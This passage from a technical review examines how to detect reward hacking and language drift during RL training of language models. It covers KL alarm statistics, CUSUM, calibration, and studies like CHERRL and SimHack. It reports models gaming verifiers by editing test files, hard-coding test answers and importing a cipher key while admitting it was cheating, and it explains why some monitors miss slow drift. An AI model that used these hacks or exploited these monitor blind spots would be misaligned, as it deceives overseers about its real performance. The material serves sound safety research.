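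3. Mix the two, giving the starting model a weight of 1/(n + 1) and the imagined policy the rest.
4. The mixture earns at least as much reward as the starting model, so it qualifies as the second checkpoint. As n grows, it gives almost no probability to ordinary human reasoning, and its language drift grows without limit.

According to the second theorem, supervised fine-tuning does have a finite limit. The theorem defines a run as any sequence of checkpoints in which each fits the training data at least as well as the one before. Because the data distribution gives some probability to every response, a checkpoint that gave almost no probability to human-like text would fit the data very badly.

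The third theorem is that, for any limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The best possible policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Its language drift is infinite because people sometimes give other answers and it never does. Any policy with finite drift therefore earns slightly less than the maximum expected reward.

### How far the theorems apply to real runs

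The first theorem shows that a drifting sequence of checkpoints exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. In practice, a policy learns from responses it has sampled, and it would almost never sample the least human-like reasoning possible. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The limit for supervised fine-tuning is also of little practical use, because it grows with the largest ratio between any response's probability in human writing and its probability in the training data, which could be extremely large.

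The consequence of the third theorem can also be nearly harmless. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and training changes only how often the policy gives the right answer. The language drift is 0.14 nats at 99% accuracy and 1.06 nats at 99.9999%, so a limit of 1.06 nats would still allow the policy to get all but one answer in a million right. But on a problem that people solve only 1% of the time, a policy with 99% accuracy must have a language drift of at least 4.5 nats, so a strict limit would greatly reduce the reward it could earn.

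This drift doesn't have to involve strange reasoning, because the theorem's proof needs only a change in the answers. Sullivan and Koller argue that such a change still counts as language drift, because if human-like but mistaken reasoning were followed by a correct answer, the words would no longer have their usual meaning. That is a reasonable concern for hard problems, but on easy ones the policy may just be making fewer careless mistakes.

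The usual drift measure, KL(policy ‖ starting model), also behaves differently from theirs because it puts the policy first. Under the same assumptions, it can't exceed the negative log-probability of the starting model's least likely response, which would be 2,560 nats for 256 tokens at 10 nats each. The proof of unlimited drift therefore doesn't apply to the drift recorded in a training log, but a limit that high isn't useful in practice.

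### The experiments on novel tasks

Sullivan and Koller then tested the narrower idea that language drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour, but not when training only brings out what the model can already do. They trained each of their three base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using DAPO and supervised fine-tuning with five random seeds each.

Nobody can compute the human distribution, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each chain of reasoning at 10% steps, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed the full chain's answer without seeing the question. The last column below gives the area between the legibility curves for RLVR and supervised fine-tuning. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

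| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The first column counts a response as correct if either its first or its last answer was right, because the untrained models kept writing after their first answer. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and it was the only model whose reasoning did not become harder to follow. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave almost the same differences (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01).

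When models trained with the same method but different seeds did the guessing, RLVR again scored worse than supervised fine-tuning for Llama and Gemma, but much better for Qwen. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each Llama and Gemma run had drifted in its own direction. A second model trained the same way might therefore interpret the first one's reasoning poorly.

The drift in these runs was mild. In one example, a groomer charges $100 with a 30% discount, and the Llama model trained with RLVR calls this "the total cost of the dog" before correctly giving the price of the grooming as $70. The model also tends to restate the quantities in the question before calculating. That alone would make the answer harder to guess from the first 60% of the text, so part of the difference may come from the order of the steps rather than odd language.

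Three small models and one dataset are also weak evidence for a general claim about novel tasks, and the experiments did not test whether limiting drift lowers reward. Measuring every checkpoint's perplexity on the human-written GSM8K solutions would estimate the change in language drift more directly, without any guessing models, because perplexity on human text tracks this kind of divergence. Supervised fine-tuning would have an advantage in that comparison if it trained on solutions of the same kind.

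An ordinary KL monitor might have ranked these runs differently. Qwen showed no loss of legibility, but it learned to stop after its answer, which could have added several nats to its KL. The alarm could then have gone off in the run with the least language drift.

### How often a healthy run sets off an alarm

Even a rule that rarely errs at one step can err often over a whole run. Suppose the alarm goes off when a reading is more than three standard deviations above its normal level. If healthy readings are independent and normally distributed, the chance of a false alarm is 0.135% per step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one is:

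1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 74%

If KL readings were normally distributed, the team would have to raise the threshold to about 3.9 standard deviations to reduce false alarms to 5% of healthy runs. But KL readings often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. If they followed a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for such data, a threshold of three standard deviations would cause a false alarm in 99.7% of healthy runs. A threshold of 4.5 standard deviations would still cause one in about two-thirds of healthy runs, compared with 0.3% if the readings were normal.

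The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common reward hacking is. Suppose that 1 run in 20 involves hacking, and that the monitor detects 90% of those runs but also goes off in 20% of healthy ones. In 1,000 runs, the alarm would go off in 45 of the 50 with hacking and 190 of the 950 without it, so only 45 of 235 alarms, or 19%, would be real. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the other assumptions.

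| Runs that hack | Healthy runs with an alarm | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 74% | 748 | 6% |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 235 | 19% |
| 1 in 20 | 2% | 64 | 70% |
| 1 in 4 | 20% | 375 | 60% |

The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example. Reward hacking occurs in only 5 of the 765 runs without an alarm, so seeing no alarm lowers the chance of hacking from 5% to 0.7%.

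The share of training runs that end in reward hacking is hard to know in advance. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, but verifiers vary in quality. When Ivison and colleagues had an AI judge examine 14,601 automatically generated tasks, it found that 76.4% had tests too weak to require a correct solution and another 10.9% gave away the answer. Training on the repaired tasks raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score from 59.8% to 65.6%, probably because the model relied less on shortcuts. A drift alarm would therefore have deserved more attention during training on the original tasks than during training on the repaired ones.

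Real KL readings are not independent either. A policy changes only a little from one step to the next, so high readings tend to follow other high readings. If readings stayed together in blocks of 20, 1,000 steps would amount to only 50 independent readings, and the three-sigma rule would go off in 6.5% of healthy runs. That figure is right only if the team knows the true standard deviation. If the team estimates it from a window of 100 steps, and each reading has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one, the estimate will be about 17% too low on average. A nominal three-sigma threshold is then really at about 2.5 standard deviations.

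Trends are a bigger problem. KL normally starts at zero and climbs, so early steps are not a fair sample of what is normal later.

### Three alarm rules on the same runs

rlwatch, a tool for monitoring reinforcement learning, shows how these difficulties affect a real detector. Its documentation page *KL divergence explosion* describes the following default rule:

1. Wait for 20 steps before raising any alarm.
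2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the KL over the last 100 steps.
3. Give a warning if the current KL is more than 3 standard deviations above that mean.
4. Give a critical alarm if it is more than 4.5 standard deviations above it.

This works for sudden jumps, but according to the page, slow drift raises the baseline along with the reading. In fact, a steady climb can't set off the alarm at any speed. If KL rises by c nats per step, the mean of the last 100 steps is about 50c below the current value and their standard deviation is 100c/√12, or about 29c, so the z-score is about 1.7 whatever c is. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues found without a penalty, the z-score peaks at about 2.4 and then falls towards 1.7.

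rlwatch can instead freeze the baseline once the first 100 steps are complete. On a steady climb, this produces the opposite error. The frozen mean equals the value at step 50, and three standard deviations add the equivalent of 87 more steps, so the warning always comes at about step 137. The critical alarm follows at about step 180. A run that drifts by 1 nat per thousand steps would trigger both as promptly as one that drifts by 100.

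A fixed limit, such as 8 nats, at least depends on how far the policy has moved. The table applies all three rules to two invented runs from the first section, with smooth readings at every step. In one, reward hacking begins at step 400. In the other, the policy reaches 10 nats at step 300 by learning a format that users like.

| Rule | Hacking run | Healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling baseline, 3 standard deviations | No alarm | No alarm |
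| Frozen baseline, 3 standard deviations | Step 137 | Step 137 |
| Fixed limit of 8 nats | Step 250 | Step 240 |

No rule separates the two runs. The fixed limit even goes off slightly earlier in the healthy one.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test is better than a threshold on single readings at detecting small but lasting changes. At each step, it takes the amount by which the reading exceeds its expected value, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a limit of 8, independent normal readings give a false alarm in about 5% of 1,000-step runs. If the readings then rise by one standard deviation and stay there, the test takes about 16 steps on average to detect the change, while a single-reading threshold with the same false-alarm rate takes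 about 500. For a jump of five standard deviations, the single-reading threshold takes one step instead of two.

CUSUM needs an expected value for every step. If a team takes that value from the flat part of an early baseline, any healthy rise will soon set off the alarm. The average of earlier healthy runs is a better source, but healthy runs with different random seeds can differ from one another throughout training, so one that stays one standard deviation above the average would also trigger the test in about 16 steps.

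### Reducing false alarms

A team can use matched clean runs to set the threshold without assuming a normal distribution or independent readings. It trains n times with the same recipe, checks that none of the runs involved reward hacking, and records the highest value that the alarm statistic reached in each. If the threshold is the largest of these values, a new healthy run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, so the false-alarm rate is 20% with four clean runs and 5% with 19. The formula for the statistic, including any expected KL curve, has to be fixed beforehand or come from other runs.

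Ivison and colleagues estimate that a commercial service would charge about $3,150 for the isolated environments used in one run of their 9-billion-parameter model. Nineteen runs would therefore cost about $60,000, not counting the training hardware. A team can reuse old runs only if the model, reward, prompts and settings are the same. Clean runs with a repaired verifier are not a perfect match for runs with the faulty one, because the repair may also change how the policy learns when it isn't reward hacking.

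Measuring KL separately for each prompt type removes false alarms caused by a changing prompt mix, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. With five prompt types and an independent 4% false-alarm rate for each, 18% of healthy runs would set off at least one alarm. The alarm threshold should therefore be calibrated on the highest reading across all types in each clean run, not on each type separately.

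Requiring two monitors to go off before raising an alarm can help more. If each catches 90% of hacking runs and goes off in 20% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent, both go off in 81% of hacking runs and 4% of healthy ones. With 1 run in 20 hacking, the share of alarms that are real rises from 19% to 52%. But if half of the healthy runs that trigger the first monitor also trigger the second, the share is only 30%. KL and response length therefore make a poor pair, since longer reasoning raises both. KL and the share of responses that edit test files would be a better pair, because few honest solutions need to edit those files.

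The response to an alarm matters as much as the rule that triggers it. The rlwatch page recommends immediately lowering the learning rate or raising the KL penalty, and considering a return to an earlier checkpoint. In the main example, acting on every alarm without checking would disrupt 190 healthy runs to fix 45. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of fixing a hacking run is more than 4.2 times the harm of disrupting a healthy one. The cause of an alarm may also lie outside the policy. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) notes that a sudden spike often comes from an unusual batch of data, and Ivison and colleagues found that unreliable sandboxes could make training collapse at step 300 when it would otherwise have run smoothly to step 1,000.

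A safer way to handle an alarm is to save a checkpoint, let the run continue and have someone read a sample of responses. If 15% of responses show reward hacking, a random sample of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%, and the reader would need about 300 responses to raise it to 95%. Choosing responses with both high reward and unusually high drift should find hacks faster, but it will miss those that resemble the reference model's ordinary output.

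Reading the reasoning can settle some cases quickly. In a light manual check of their trained model, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the model imported a cipher's key from the program's memory instead of recovering it by analysing the cipher's output. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, then submitted the solution anyway. Language drift of the kind that Sullivan and Koller describe would make such a statement harder to find, so even drift that isn't hacking can slow the investigation of the next alarm.

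## Tests of drift monitors against known onsets

A fair test of a drift monitor needs training runs in which someone has dated the onset of reward hacking by other means, along with similar runs without reward hacking. At each step of a run, the monitor would use only the data available by then. Researchers would measure its lead times and count its misses and false alarms. Of the studies that come closest to this, some measure distance from a reference model but don't follow a run step by step, while others date the onset carefully but test other kinds of detector.

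### Distance from a trusted policy

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduces Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting bad policies. The researchers trained small networks of various sizes to drive cars in a traffic simulator or to set social-distancing rules in a simulated COVID epidemic, using proxy rewards with known flaws. One of them labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the team excluded ambiguous cases. A detector is given one trusted policy, from one of the smaller or mid-sized networks, and must identify the problematic policies without access to the true reward.

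Their detectors work much like a KL monitor:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, 5 times for traffic and 32 times for COVID.
2. At regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation, using the Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance.
3. Average the distances over the run, or take their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher distance score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random distance scores would give an AUROC of 50%.

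| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
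| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task, and none is best on every task. In the COVID task, taking the range instead of the mean raises the Hellinger score from 59.5% to 88.1%. The problematic policies there impose restrictions earlier than the trusted policy would, so they may differ from it sharply at a few decisive moments and very little otherwise, and a mean would dilute those sharp differences.

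These percentages come from few policies. With six problematic and seven acceptable COVID policies, there are 42 pairs to rank, so each pair accounts for 2.4 percentage points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, using the threshold that works best in hindsight. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. For merging traffic with wrong weights, it is 0.824 for all three detectors. Flagging all ten policies gives the same score, since seven of them are problematic.

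The weakest traffic results come from the task that rewards average speed instead of commute time. Smaller networks learn to merge onto the highway with little disruption. Larger ones stop the merging car on the ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast but leaves the car's passengers stuck. This large change in behaviour barely showed up in the mean distance from the trusted policy, perhaps because the 16 acceptable policies also differed from that policy, a network with one layer of four hidden units.

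Pan and colleagues studied nine flawed setups. The true reward fell in five of them, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. They call these falls phase transitions and warn that extrapolating the trend would not have predicted them. But the transitions occur between separately trained networks of different sizes, so Polynomaly can't show how many training steps of warning a distance measure would give. Polynomaly also compares only actions, and the later insulin experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests that comparing the situations a policy reaches might work better.

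### KL readings from an image generator

The more recent *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does follow KL through training, although in an image model. The study trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo against four reward models at once. Two of them, CLIP and ICT, score how well an image matches its prompt, and the other two, HPS and HP, predict which images people will prefer. Human experts judged that hacking caused by HPS began at step 200, when the images became over-saturated and developed vertical stripes.

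To see whether simple statistics would have revealed this, the researchers generated 50 images from one prompt at each of five checkpoints:

| Statistic | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| KL, CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| KL, ICT | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| KL, HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
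| Mean HPS score | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| Mean CLIP score | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.159 |

Ba and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable pattern. They found nothing distinctive at step 200 in the mean scores or their standard deviations. KL did spike there, but for all four reward models together, so the spike couldn't show which one was responsible.

For an early warning, the alarm's timing is a bigger problem than its failure to identify the cause, which a team could work out by looking at the images. The KL readings at step 100, the last checkpoint before the onset, were all below 10, so the alarm would have come with the hacking rather than before it. By step 300 every reading was back to about 6 or lower, even though the hacking had not been fixed. A rule that required two consecutive HPS readings above 10 would not have raised an alarm until step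 500.

This KL may also be a different quantity from the one in a language model's training log. The paper describes it as divergence from a reference distribution and gives a separate value for each reward model, which suggests that it compares distributions of scores rather than the probabilities of the images. The readings depend heavily on the prompt. At step 300, the CLIP-based KL was 13.2 for one prompt and 4.9 for another. The tables include no healthy run, so they don't show how often KL spikes when nothing is wrong.

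The mean CLIP score had already fallen by 7% between steps 100 and 200, while the mean ICT score had risen by 6%. The mean HPS score also fell, which is odd because reward hacking normally raises the score that the policy is exploiting. With one prompt and no control run, it is hard to say whether this divergence between reward models was a warning or ordinary variation.

In the actual training, Ba and colleagues instead had GPT-4o inspect the images every 100 steps. It agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and each inspection cost $0.015. They first gave it descriptions of how images break down under each of the four reward models, so the agreement rate applies to failures whose appearance was known beforehand. The rate also doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms.

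### Six training runs with planted flaws

The experiments with flawed judges described in the first section provide much better reference onsets for language models. In CHERRL, the setup used by Wang and colleagues, an AI judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response shows a chosen habit. The habits were certain words or phrases, a fixed format, a polite and reassuring tone, and self-praise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. In the other two, the policy never learned to exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench.

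The reference onsets come from the twelve pairs of thresholds mentioned in the first section. The gap between the total score and the rubric score has to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, meaning that roughly 16%, 20% or 24% of responses collect the bonus. The habit also has to appear in 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the responses with a total score of at least 0.99. These thresholds mark a much earlier onset than the 50% threshold that Deng and colleagues use. To check that a reader could recognize the habits, five of the researchers labelled 120 responses without knowing which step they came from. All five agreed on 71% of them, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring grades, such as weak and stable use of the habit.

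The runs also show how often a monitor has to run. In the HealthBench run that rewarded a closing phrase, the habit's prevalence rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111, so a team that evaluated every 50 steps could have missed the whole rise. In the VerInstruct format run, prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. That format was hard for the model, which produced it in only 66% of attempts even when told to.

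### How the log readers scored

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to find the onset from the training log, which contained the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics. The agent was not told about the bonus. It compared early and late checkpoints, formed a hypothesis about which habit the policy had learned, counted how often that habit appeared and narrowed down the step at which it took hold. The researchers compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on three Claude models. They also tested fixed monitors that read three responses, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

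| Detector | VerInstruct self-praise | VerInstruct words | VerInstruct format | HealthBench phrase | HealthBench tone | HealthBench self-praise | Average error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference onset | 478 | 116 | 301 | 91 | 68 | 460 | – |
| Log-reading agent, best version | 482 | 132 | 383 | 86 | 75 | 454 | 20 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 463 | 218 | 437 | 93 | 68 | 446 | 45 |
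| Claude Code, Opus | 470 | 151 | 121 | 110 | 90 | 450 | 46 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 490 | 150 | 331 | 100 | 101 | 158 | 70 |
| Fixed monitor | 332 | 169 | 283 | none | none | none | 72 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw scores | 290 | 190 | 263 | none | none | none | 100 |

The agent's largest error, 82 steps in the format run, is less serious than it seems because the onset ranges from step 301 to step 443 across the twelve threshold combinations. The fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, even with access to the scores, and their averages cover only the runs they detected. The agent cost about five cents per run in computing charges, compared with $1.56 for the Opus version of Claude Code.

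The detectors read each log after the run had ended, so these results don't measure early warning. An agent that reports an onset at step 482 may have recognized the habit from responses written a hundred steps later. When the researchers limited how many investigative actions the agent could take, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the habit was obvious. During training, the agent would not have those late responses for comparison.

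The scoring also counts an early answer as an error, although a team that wants a warning would often welcome one. The fixed monitor placed the onset of the VerInstruct self-praise run 146 steps before the reference onset and described the problem as "compliance signaling", which is close to the real habit, so it may have detected the first examples. For the HealthBench self-praise run, Haiku answered step 158 and explained that responses were getting longer. In live use, that would have been a false alarm in a run that went wrong 300 steps later. A score for early warning should therefore check the stated reason as well as the date.

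Wang and colleagues tested every detector in the comparison only on the six runs that hacked. They report no false-alarm rate for the two runs that didn't hack or for the runs they trained without any bonus.

### Running drift monitors on the same runs

KL, perplexity and repetition were not among the detectors in that comparison. The agent did count suspicious phrases once it had a hypothesis, which resembles the word-frequency scans described earlier, but the paper doesn't score phrase counts separately. The setup would nevertheless suit a direct test of drift monitors:

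1. On each dataset, train several runs with the bonus switched off and set every alarm threshold from those runs.
2. At each step of every run, have the policy answer the same monitoring prompts. Record its total KL from the starting model, output perplexity, entropy, response length, repetition and word frequencies.
3. Replay the hacking runs in order and note the first step at which each monitor raises an alarm.
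4. Compare that step with the reference onset and with the step at which the rubric score starts to fall. Count alarms in the non-hacking runs separately.

Part of this work would require no new training, because a team could compute repetition, word frequencies and perplexity under the starting model from the responses saved in the logs. Computing KL also requires the policy's log-probabilities, or the checkpoints to recompute them.

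Suppose the starting model used the rewarded closing phrase in 1% of its HealthBench answers. By the two-outcome formula, raising that share to 20% requires a KL of at least 0.43 nats, and raising it to 60% requires at least 2.1. A rise of 1.7 nats in 18 steps should be visible if the rest of the drift is smooth. If the starting model already used the phrase in 10% of answers, the minimum at 20% is only 0.04 nats, so KL would be almost uninformative at the onset. The VerInstruct run that rewarded certain words may be such a case, since Wang and colleagues note that those words were already present before the hacking stabilized.

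Perplexity and repetition counts within a response would probably miss a polite closing phrase or a sentence of self-praise. Self-BLEU or a scan for common phrases should do better.

Even perfect results on the existing runs would leave wide uncertainty. If a monitor detected all six hacking runs, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. If it raised no alarms in the two non-hacking settings, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. More seeds and more varied flaws would narrow these ranges.

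One statistic from CHERRL did anticipate the onsets. Using the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the odds that a successful response showed a given habit by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On VerInstruct, this odds ratio was 1.09 for the rewarded words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the onsets came at steps 116, 301 and 478, respectively. HealthBench showed a similar order. A habit that is more common in good answers probably spreads while the policy is learning to answer well, and the bonus then amplifies it. A team could calculate this ratio for a habit it already suspects, but would also need a trustworthy measure of success.

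### Thirty to a hundred steps of warning

The most specific published claim about lead time comes from a practitioner. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) writes that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The book covers small-budget RLVR on one or a few GPUs and draws on runs in mathematics, web search and software repair. Verma recommends monitoring entropy, the mean and spread of the reward, KL from the reference model, gradient size, and the share of outputs in the wrong format.

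The dashboard chapter also advises immediate action if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row or if KL exceeds about 0.5. Verma presents these values as defaults to adjust and advises choosing them before the run starts. The chapter doesn't specify whether the KL limit applies to a token or to a whole response. A limit of 0.5 nats per response would be very low for an ordinary RLHF run, but at 0.5 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer could drift by 500 nats before the alarm went off.

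The lead time is measured to the point at which the reward breaks, which fits training collapse much better than reward hacking. In the collapse that Verma describes as the most common, entropy slides from about 0.4 to below 0.05, all the responses to a prompt become identical, and the policy stops learning. The reward eventually shows it. In the book's entries on reward hacking, by contrast, the reward stays flat or keeps rising:

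| Failure in Verma's catalogue | Reward | Other signs | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Spread falls to zero | Entropy falls, KL spikes | 20–50 |
| Hacking by repetition | Flat or rising | KL rises, a separate judge's scores fall | 50–150 |
| Drift from the reference | Rising | KL climbs without limit, held-out scores fall | 100–300 |
| Length bias | Rising | Answers lengthen, accuracy levels off | 100–200 |

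Verma mentions one reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Lead time can't be measured to a break in that reward curve, because there was none. For reward hacking, the useful lead time is the time from the KL alarm to the fall in held-out scores. The catalogue lists those two signs together but doesn't give their order.

Some of the advice probably still carries over. A policy that earns reward with repetitive nonsense should change KL and entropy well before anyone reads its answers. But the 30-to-100-step figure is a summary of experience, and the dashboard chapter doesn't report how many healthy runs crossed the same thresholds. An entropy alarm especially needs that comparison with healthy runs, because RLVR normally lowers entropy.

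### Outliers inside a reward model

A monitor could also measure drift in a reward model's internal representation of responses. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to compress each response into a small representation that keeps what predicts human preference and discards the rest. After reinforcement learning, responses that GPT-4 judged over-optimized tended to lie far from the starting model's responses in this representation. Examples included excessive caution, answers that ignored the request and long stretches of meaningless repetition.

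Their detector, the Cluster Separation Index, groups the trained policy's responses into clusters. For each cluster, it multiplies the number of responses by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model, then adds up the results. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5, and the other 50 form one at a distance of 20. The index is 475 + 1,000 = 1,475. If those 50 were also at a distance of 0.5, it would be 500. A hack in 5% of responses can therefore nearly triple the index, which makes it potentially much more sensitive than mean KL. Because the index is a sum, the number of responses must be the same at every checkpoint.

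In a run with an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues call this timely detection. The run used human preference data and had no gold score to date the onset independently, so the jump shows when outliers appeared but doesn't give a lead time. The researchers list some latency and the need to process a test set at each check among the method's limitations. The index also depends on the compressed representation, because outliers had little relation to over-optimization in reward models trained without it.

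The survey by Wang and colleagues groups this index with other tools that examine more than the output distribution. One, Evaluator Stress Tests, makes controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training. Another separates the features that a reward model relies on to isolate the spurious ones.

A classifier can detect hacking more directly from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a response. The classifier learns from labelled examples which activation patterns accompany hacking. The detector from *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, described in the section on perplexity, works this way and separated exploits from good responses better than GPT-4 did. That comparison used a fixed collection of responses, but early warning depends on how the classifier performs when hacks are still rare. If 1% of responses hack, a classifier that catches 90% of them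 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 5.85% of all responses, compared with 5% when there are no hacks. In a batch of 512 responses, the flagged share has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the increase would be hard to see.

### Disagreement among reward models

Several reward models trained on different data or from different starting points should give similar scores to ordinary responses and different scores to unfamiliar ones. If four models score a response at 0.8 each, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is zero. Scores of 1.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same mean but a variance of 0.12, which suggests that one model has a weakness the policy may be exploiting. Training can subtract a multiple of this variance from the reward, as Coste and colleagues did with reward-model ensembles. A team could instead log the variance and use it as an alarm.

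The image experiments contain some evidence for such an alarm. When Ba and colleagues trained against CLIP alone, the scores changed as follows relative to the original model:

| Reward model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
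| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

By step 300, the policy's scores from the two models of human preference had fallen, while its CLIP score was still rising. Its ICT score rose too, presumably because ICT also measures how well an image fits its prompt. Adding a second model of the same kind as CLIP would have given false reassurance, so a team should choose models that are likely to make different mistakes. The table doesn't show when over-optimization began in this run, and some disagreement between models is normal. In another run, trained on HPS alone, the best checkpoint beat the original model on HPS for 88.3% of prompts but on CLIP for only 37.1%.

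CHERRL could not fairly test this signal with its existing judges. Its reference onset already depends on the gap between a flawed score and a clean one, so an alarm based on that gap would succeed almost by definition. Using an independent judge with its own flaws would be a better test.

### Forecasting the onset before training

Deng and colleagues try to predict, before a run starts, when half the responses will be hacks, instead of monitoring the run. Their coding tasks have two known loopholes. The model can define the function that tests its own code, or it can hard-code answers to test cases shown in the prompt. The starting model's hacking rate was a poor predictor, because some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach that point.

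The SimHack simulator leaves out the language model and tracks only the probabilities that a response to each prompt is correct, hacked or something else. At each simulated step it draws a batch of responses, scores each against the others for the same prompt, and shifts the log-odds of correct and hacked responses accordingly. A successful hack on one prompt can also raise the odds of hacking on others, by amounts learned from real runs.

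For example, suppose that 20% of the responses to a prompt are initially correct, 1% are hacks and 79% are other responses. If training adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct response and 5 to those of a hack, both relative to "other", the share of hacks rises to 53%, while correct responses only slip to 19% and other responses fall to 28%.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. This was half the error of estimates from five real runs of the target recipe. For the 20th percentile of the onset, which a cautious team might use to decide when to stop, the simulator was only slightly better than the five runs, with an error score of 0.079 compared with 0.083.

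Researchers can also use the forecasts to adjust the training recipe. Four prompt orderings chosen with the simulator delayed the real onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orderings. Starting with easy problems made the onset earlier, possibly because correct answers became rare once only hard problems were left. Sampling more responses per prompt could also make it earlier, since each extra response is another chance for the hack to appear.

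The simulator depends on a program that recognizes the hack, so it can't forecast a habit that nobody has thought to label, whereas a drift monitor might still react to one. A forecast could still make drift readings more useful. For instance, a team could read more responses as the predicted onset approaches.

SimHack's data may be more valuable than its forecasts for testing drift monitors. The data cover 325 runs and more than 19 million responses, with hacking labelled at every step, and Deng and colleagues plan to release them. Some of the recipes differ in the strength of their KL penalty, so researchers could check whether a stronger penalty delays hacking or only prevents a KL alarm from detecting it. Each run took about 28 GPU hours on average, so the 19 clean runs (with the loophole closed) needed for a 5% false-alarm rate would take about 530 GPU hours.
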